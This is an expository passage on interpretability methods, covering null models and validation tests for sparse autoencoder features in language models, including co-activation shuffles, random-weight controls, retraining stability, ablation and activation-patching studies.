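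For co-activation, researchers can record when each feature fires across many inputs, then shuffle each feature's record separately. Every feature still fires as often and as strongly as before, but on random inputs. If two features each fire on $k$ of $N$ inputs, they will share $k^2/N$ on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about

$$J = \frac{k}{2N - k}$$

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same formula for two random selections of features. With 100 firings each in a million tokens, chance alone gives a Jaccard index $J$ of 0.00005, so even a small $J$ can be far above chance.

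A complete shuffle, across all tokens, can set the chance baseline too low. Suppose two features each fire on 10,000 of a million tokens, but only in computer code, which makes up 100,000 of the tokens. After a complete shuffle, they share about 100 tokens. If they fire independently within the code, they actually share about 1,000. That is ten times the shuffled baseline, although the features have nothing in common except that both fire only in code. Shuffling only among code tokens gives the correct baseline for testing whether the features have any further connection.

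Features tend to fire in bursts. A feature for French may fire on hundreds of tokens in a row, and shuffling its activations scatters them. This doesn't change the average overlap, but it makes large accidental overlaps look rarer than they are. Researchers can instead shift the feature's whole sequence of activations along the text, far enough to break any real link with another feature but not so far that the kind of text changes.

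Shuffling a finished table of co-activations is a weaker method than shuffling the original records, because it can create impossible values. Fel and colleagues kept the table's diagonal, which holds each feature's own activity, and randomly rearranged the values for pairs. This preserves the overall distribution of co-activation but not each feature's share of it. A rare feature can therefore receive a value that belonged to two very common ones, even if it fired too rarely to produce that value.

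Even a correlation may need a baseline other than zero. Fel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between each pair's co-activation and the dot product of its directions. They also noticed that multiplying these two quantities for every pair, including each feature paired with itself, and adding up the products gives the total squared length of the reconstructed activations. That total is always positive, so some of the correlation may come from the arithmetic of reconstruction rather than from any tendency of related features to be close.

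Random rotation is a useful null for comparing two sets of directions, such as the dictionaries of two SAEs. Applying the same rotation to every direction in one set preserves the angles within that set and its spectrum (how the variance is divided among its principal components), and changes only its alignment with the other set. Because those angles don't change, rotation can't provide a null for pairs within a single dictionary.

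A full rotation also moves the crowded region, so if both sets originally crowded around the same directions, the null again underestimates chance overlap. One remedy is to subtract the average and flip the signs of randomly chosen principal components. The variance along each component stays the same, so both sets remain crowded in the same places, but particular directions no longer line up. This works poorly if one component accounts for most of the variance, because flipping it mostly reverses the sign of every cosine.

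### Networks with random weights

A more drastic control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. The 2025 paper shows a similar result for a copy of the language model BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several measures of the model's activity correlated at the usual 5% significance level with whether the review was positive, again without correction.

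Researchers tried this control on heatmaps first. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively through the whole network, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a linear model, $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so a gradient heatmap has to change with the weights. But some popular methods produced maps that hardly depended on the weights, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). One of them was guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients backwards. If two such maps highlight the same place, the overlap may come more from the image than from either network.

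*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the test proves, because its outcome depends on the task. If an image contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that trace it. The paper used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct answer. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test, producing maps that looked clearly different from a random network's. Ordinary gradients also passed. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be sensitive to learning on other tasks.

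Random networks also produce SAE features that seem meaningful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had redrawn at random with the same average and variance. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which marked tokens had activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgments were about the same for trained and random networks. They stayed near chance in a control that replaced the usual vector with fresh random noise at every token. In the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

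Still, most features in the random networks fired on one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while features in later layers of the trained networks fired on a wider range of tokens. This suggests that those later features represented something more abstract. Heap and colleagues think the random networks may preserve, or even amplify, structure already present in text.

A random network is a strict null for some questions. The words "New" and "York" often occur together, so features for them will fire in the same passages even if the network has learned nothing. Treating that level of co-activation as chance would discard a pair that is linked in the text, though the link didn't come from training. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes separating patterns in the data from the model's own processing as an open problem.

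Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but fixed every decoder direction in the SAE at a random value and trained only the rest of the SAE. For Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the share of variance explained from 0.85 to 0.58 in one SAE design. In another design, the single best feature for a concept still identified it with 70% accuracy, the same as in a fully trained SAE. The angles between these features can't reflect their meaning, because the team set the directions at random before training.

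The closest match to a trained SAE came from a looser version, in which each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. This version is far from random, because a cosine of 0.8 allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to be orthogonal to its starting point.

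### Three nulls for the same pairs

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) applied several nulls to one test. Li trained pairs of SAEs separately on the same layer of an image model and matched their features by decoder direction. A matched pair of features passed if removing one changed the model's output in nearly the same way as removing the other. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and size of the SAE.

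| Null model | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|
| Second SAE has random decoder directions | 0 of 9,600 |
| Second SAE trained on random data with the layer's covariance | 1 of 5,120 |
| Each feature given another feature's match | 0 of 4,608 |

Of these nulls, the covariance null is the most informative about crowding, because it repeats SAE training on data with the same crowded directions but no other structure. The SAEs with random decoders also differed from the trained ones in other ways, such as having two to five times as many features active at once. Swapping the matches is a weak test, because a randomly chosen feature is unlikely to resemble the original at all. Giving each feature its second-best match would be a harder test.

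### A chance ratio for features

Testing every pair in a dictionary separately would take billions of shuffles. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, the smallest possible p-value from $B$ random draws is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 shuffles can give a p-value below 0.05 for one pair. But to keep the risk of any false discovery across 134 million pairs to at most 5%, the standard correction requires a p-value below about $4 \times 10^{-10}$ for each pair, which takes roughly 2.7 billion shuffles.

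It is much cheaper to count pairs in groups, as El-Badry and colleagues did for stars. Suppose 1,000 pairs of features have a PMI between 6 and 7, and the same search through shuffled records finds 400 such pairs, averaged over many shuffles. The chance ratio is

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{null}}}{N_{\text{candidates}}} = \frac{400}{1{,}000} = 0.4$$

About 40% of the candidates are therefore probably accidental. If the accidental ones were independent, their number would typically vary by about 20 either way. The real uncertainty is larger because one feature can belong to many pairs.

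The 40% is an average for the whole bin, and it can hide large differences:

| Pairs in the bin | Candidates | Pairs in the null | Chance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features rare | 600 | 388 | 0.65 |
| At least one feature common | 400 | 12 | 0.03 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 0.40 |

Rare features produce more high PMIs by chance here because a high PMI can come from very little evidence. If two features each fire 100 times in a million tokens, firing together once gives them a PMI of 6.6, and about 1% of unrelated pairs this rare will do so. A researcher who matched the null only on PMI would trust common features too little and rare ones too much.

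About 388 of the 600 rare pairs are probably accidental, but the PMI and firing rates don't show which ones. Splitting the bin by further measurements can help, but each split makes the bins smaller, and a bin with three candidates and one null pair gives a very unreliable ratio. The ratio also depends on how the null is built. If many of the candidates fire only in code, shuffling within code could raise the null count from 400 to 900 even though the candidate pairs are unchanged.

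A chance ratio of 0.03 is therefore a good reason to investigate a pair, but deciding whether the pair is accidental takes a measurement that wasn't used to form the bin. Such a measurement can also test the ratio. If researchers removed the features in a sample of pairs from each bin, the effects on the model's output should be related more often for pairs in bins with low ratios than for pairs in bins with high ones.

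## Testing a pair by retraining and by intervention

Researchers have two ways to test a pair with a measurement that wasn't used to select it. They can retrain the SAE and see whether the two features are still close, much as astronomers check whether two stars move together. Or they can change one feature inside the model and see whether the other changes too.

### How many features survive retraining

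Training an SAE twice on the same activations, from different random starting weights, produces two different dictionaries. They list their features in different orders, so researchers have to match the features before comparing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one across the dictionaries so that the pairs' average cosine similarity is as high as possible. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7.

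Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared only 42% of their features, even though they were trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the features without a match seem meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well (0.865 out of 1), but its similarity to its assigned partner was only 0.10. TopK SAEs, which let a fixed number of features fire on each token, shared fewer features than SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty.

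Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using three language models and four SAE designs. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features, and ReLU is the standard design with a sparsity penalty.

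| SAE design | Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Shared (both cosines also above 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well with a largely different set of features.

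The partner agreement may be high partly because the runs started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues list, the partners have the same position in both dictionaries (feature 2782 in each, for instance), which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights had differed. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about an earlier study of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from the same random seed.

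### Why a missing pair proves little

None of these studies followed pairs of features, but their results suggest that in most pairs, at least one feature will not recur. If 42% of features recur, and the two features in a pair recur independently, both will recur in about 18% of pairs. If 30% of features recur, both will recur in 9% of pairs. Related features may recur together more often than this, but nobody seems to have measured it.

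Suppose a retrained SAE contains 18% of real pairs and 5% of accidental ones, and a researcher initially gives a pair a 50% chance of being real. That probability rises to 78% if the pair reappears and falls only to 46% if it doesn't.

One reason features go missing is that different dictionaries can describe the same region equally well. For example, three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane can together reconstruct any point in it, because every point is a sum of positive amounts of at most two of them. Rotating all three directions by 60 degrees gives a set that works just as well, but each new direction has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest original ones. The 0.7 criterion would therefore count all three original features as missing, even though both sets reconstruct the same plane.

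Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in real SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, under a looser criterion that required only one similar decoder direction. About half of the features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none. The unstable features were concentrated in a narrower range of directions than the stable ones, and this range was much the same in every run.

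Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether rotation could cause such instability by making artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. Retrained SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but recovered the features in the plane only about 25% of the time. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in real models, but when a pair is missing from a second dictionary, it makes sense to check whether that dictionary covers the plane that the two directions span.

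A missing pair may matter less to the model's predictions, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable features from the SAE's reconstruction, the predictions changed much less than when they removed stable ones, even after roughly adjusting for how often each kind fired.

If both features reappear, researchers still have to measure the distance between them again. Two features with a decoder cosine of 0.9 are 26 degrees apart. With a matching threshold of 0.7, each can have a match up to 46 degrees away, so the two matches could be as much as 117 degrees apart.

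Recurrence is also a better sign that a feature reflects something the model learned than a convincing label is. In a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared consistently, although automatically written labels could still score well. But a recurring pair needn't be linked inside the model. All the SAEs learn from the same activations, so two features can stay close just because the properties they represent often occur together in the text.

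Changing the inputs takes less compute than retraining and can expose some of these cases. It can't affect the decoder cosine, which is fixed once training ends, but it can change the co-activation. For example, two features might fire together mostly because the sample repeats one software licence thousands of times. On text without the licence, their co-activation should fall to the level expected by chance.

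### Removing one feature and measuring another

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested links between features by intervention. They looked for triples of a state feature $s$ in the residual stream before a layer, an update feature $u$ in the output of the layer's feed-forward component, and a target feature $t$ in the residual stream after the layer. For example, a state feature for "Texas" might combine with an update feature for "capital city" to activate a target feature for "Austin".

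Their main experiment covered one layer of Pythia-160M and used three SAEs with 33,024 features each. They ran 20 million tokens through the model and scored about 199 million candidate triples with

$$I = \frac{\mathrm{E}[t \mid s, u] - \mathrm{E}[t \mid s] - \mathrm{E}[t \mid u] + \mathrm{E}[t]}{\mathrm{std}(t)}$$

Here $\mathrm{E}[t \mid s, u]$ is the target's average strength when both other features fire. The score is high if the target is more active than you would expect from the separate effects of $s$ and $u$. After discarding those with too few examples and pruning the rest, the team had 262,735 triples left.

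They tested each of these on 4 million tokens. Wherever $s$ and $u$ both fired, they removed the update feature's contribution and measured the target again. If $\tilde{t}$ is the target's strength after the removal, the ablation score is

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{E}[t \mid s, u] - \mathrm{E}[\tilde{t} \mid s, u]}{\mathrm{std}(t)}$$

An effect counted as strong if $A$ was at least 2 in either direction, and 38,125 triples (14.5%) met this criterion. In 88.0% of these, both the state feature and the update feature had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with the target. Both cosines were below 0.4 in 62.1% of the strong triples.

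However, a high decoder cosine was a good sign of a link. Of the 3,211 triples in which the update and target features had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had a strong effect, compared with 13.8% of the rest. But a search for cosines that high would have found only 6% of the strong effects.

The result is stronger evidence against decoder cosine than against geometry in general. If the update feature fires with strength $f_u$, removing it takes $f_u d_u$ out of the residual stream. Before the SAE selects which features fire, this changes the target's reading by exactly

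$$-f_u\,(e_t \cdot d_u)$$

The effect therefore depends on the target's encoder direction and on how strongly the update feature fires, neither of which is included in decoder cosine. An update feature with a strength of 20 can change the target's reading by 6 even if $e_t \cdot d_u$ is only 0.3. The test measures only the change in the target feature, so it doesn't show whether that change affects the model's output.

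Two standard deviations may also be a low bar for a feature that rarely fires. Suppose a target fires on one token in a thousand, always with strength 10. Its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.32, so a change of 0.64, about 6% of its usual strength, would count as strong. In a smaller test, Droste and colleagues removed state features and measured the update features. The effect reached two standard deviations in 3,765 of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, and the median effect was 40.6.

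The results for a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, were weaker. Droste and colleagues found 231,198 triples but tested only the 30,000 with the highest interaction scores. Of the 12,139 with strong effects, 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7, and only 18.9% had both below 0.4. The 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines would have included 68.2% of those 12,139. The share of strong effects that decoder cosine misses therefore seems to depend on the model, the SAE and the choice of triples to test.

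### Close matches that never fire

Removing an SAE feature can have no effect even when its direction almost perfectly matches that of a true feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, showed this in a small artificial network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 input features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of the features well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the network and matched each of the 22 known directions to the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring the sign of the cosine. Bal then presented each known feature alone, 500 times, and recorded whether its match fired.

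One SAE allowed four active features at a time and had recovered all 22 directions. The other allowed 13 and was poor by design. Bal later repeated the experiment with stricter controls on randomness and also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small.

| SAE | Minimum cosine for a match | Matches examined | Matches that never fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, first run | 0.90 | 22 | 2 |
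| Good, repeat | 0.90 | 22 | 2 |
| Poor, first run | none | 22 | 17 |
| Poor, repeat | 0.90 | 18 | 3 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.50 | 7 | 1 |

Most of the 17 inert matches probably had cosines below 0.90, although Bal's abstract describes them as having cosines of at least 0.90. SAEs with the poor setting had on average only two or three matches that close, and Bal names only one inert match above the threshold, at 0.92. The 3 of 18 from the repeat is therefore a better estimate of how often a close match is inert in the poor SAE.

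All the inert matches in the repeat involved features that the network had stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions, with cosines of about −0.9998. The SAE learned one feature for each pair, which could fire for only one of the two. For example, SAE feature 78 fired every time Bal presented input feature 1 and never for input feature 8, but it counted as a nearly perfect match for both because Bal had ignored the sign of the cosine. A matching rule that kept the sign would have rejected all these inert matches.

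Inert features can still be useful for steering. When Bal set SAE feature 78 to a negative value, which the SAE never produces, the network's output for input feature 8 rose by 310 times the average change in its other outputs. So removing a feature may have no effect even though forcing it to a chosen value does.

For GPT-2, Bal wrote eight prompts about each of 83 concepts and eight unrelated prompts for comparison. Each concept's direction was the difference between the average activations on its prompts and on the unrelated ones. Only seven concepts had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of these matches never fired. With so few cases, the true rate of matches that never fire could be anywhere from under 1% to about 58%.

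Bal found that the same few SAE features were the nearest match for unrelated concepts. One was nearest to eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, at cosines between 0.30 and 0.70. Bal says a handful of features match dozens of concepts, though the four Bal names account for 22 of the 83 concepts. Every concept has a nearest feature, however poor the match, and concept directions that share a common component tend to have the same nearest feature. The overlap increased when Bal added prompts that all followed one template, which fits this explanation. Two concepts can therefore share a nearest feature without being related.

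### Can an intervention mislead?

An intervention can also create an effect that the model doesn't normally produce. The dispute about this concerns activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model (the source) into another (the base). To patch only along a direction $v$ of length 1, they use

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

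If the output changes as though a property of the input had changed, researchers may conclude that the model stores that property along $v$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that this can be an illusion. In their simplest example, a network turns an input $x$ into three hidden activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first activation never affects the output, and the second is always zero. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

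| Direction patched | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches make the network behave as if its input were 5, but the last one does so by using a difference in the disconnected activation, $h_1$, to switch on the dormant one, $h_2$.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name, such as one in which Mary and John go shopping and John gives something to Mary. GPT-2 has to supply the final "Mary", which it does partly by tracking which name came first. The team used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect. In one feed-forward layer, patching along the resulting direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while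 patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the output of the next set of weights, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

They don't reject the method altogether. In the residual stream, a trained direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, usually reversing it, and by 127.5% when the ignored part of the direction was removed. Further tests convinced them that GPT-2 really uses this direction.

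In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. They applied it to $(0, 0, 1)$, the direction that the small network obviously uses. Removing the part that the output ignores leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Using this vector in the patching formula raises the output from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the full change to 5.

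This calculation leaves the shortened direction with a length below 1. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full change, but rescaling also restores the full change for the supposedly illusory direction, because only one direction affects this network's output, so the test then finds no illusion in either case. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the direction the network uses does. The objection therefore holds for the small network, but it doesn't explain why a direction in GPT-2 had a much larger effect than the layer that contains it.

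Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the feed-forward direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. They point out that reducing a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a drop of about 50% on Makelov and colleagues' measure, without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that shifts the preference by half can matter even if it never changes the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues think a well-supported case would reveal hidden causal structure in the model, and they wouldn't call it an illusion.

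Christopher Potts, who co-wrote this reply, later worked on a study that takes part of the original concern seriously. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several common interventions, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, produce activations unlike those the model produces naturally. Combining coordinates from two natural activations can have this effect. If all natural activations lie within distance 1 of (0, 0), then taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 away.

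Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the shift without lowering the patch's accuracy. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reduces the risk in another way, by looking for parts of the activation space that vary as independently as possible rather than selecting directions for their effect.

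The most recent work measures how much of an effect comes from the search for a direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare patching each trained direction with patching the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In Makelov and colleagues' feed-forward layer, the rest of the layer must therefore have pushed the preference about 55 percentage points the other way.

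In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,630 places where patching the whole state had no clear effect in the expected direction. At 4,300 of them, patching a trained direction did have such an effect, though usually a small one. DAS normally keeps rewarding a direction for larger effects. When they instead trained the direction to match the whole state's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

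They don't claim to have settled whether such effects are illusions. Their comparison wouldn't flag the disputed direction in the small network, because patching the whole state there also gives 5. But it would flag the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust, since patching the whole residual stream reduced the preference by only 123.6%.

Neither Bal nor Droste and colleagues trained directions to have large effects, so this kind of inflation doesn't apply to their results. But removing a feature can leave the model with an unnatural activation. It would help to also replace the whole layer's output with its output on a similar input where the feature is naturally inactive, and compare the two effects.

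### Near or far, linked or unlinked

Closeness and effect are separate properties, and Droste and colleagues' experiment on Pythia-160M includes pairs with all four combinations of the two. In the table, "near" means that the update and target features have a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, and "linked" means that removing the update feature had a strong effect on the target.

| | Linked | Unlinked | Share linked |
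|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2,254 | 957 | 70.2% |
| Far | 35,871 | 223,653 | 13.8% |

The researchers had selected these triples as promising, so the share of linked pairs would probably be much lower in a random sample.

SAE feature 78 and input feature 1 in Bal's network point in almost the same direction, and they are also linked. The SAE feature fired every time the input feature was present, and removing the SAE feature reduced the network's output for input feature 1 by 535 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

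In Bal's first run, one SAE feature had an absolute cosine of 0.92 with the known direction of an input feature but never fired when that input feature was present, so removing it changed nothing. This pair is the closest equivalent of an optical double.

The "capital city" and "Austin" features in the earlier example could be far apart, with nearly perpendicular decoder directions, and still be causally linked. If "capital city" fires strongly and the encoder for "Austin" responds to it even slightly, removing "capital city" could switch off "Austin".

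Most pairs of features in a large dictionary are presumably far apart and unlinked, meaning that their directions are dissimilar and neither feature affects the other. A feature for percentage signs and one for French poetry would probably be such a pair.

El-Badry and colleagues' catalogue has no equivalent of the far and linked pairs. Hardly any binaries are wider than a parsec, so a search limited to close pairs misses very few. Linked features can be any distance apart. In the insecure-code example, an auditor who tested only the neighbours of a suspicious feature could therefore miss most of the features that affect it.
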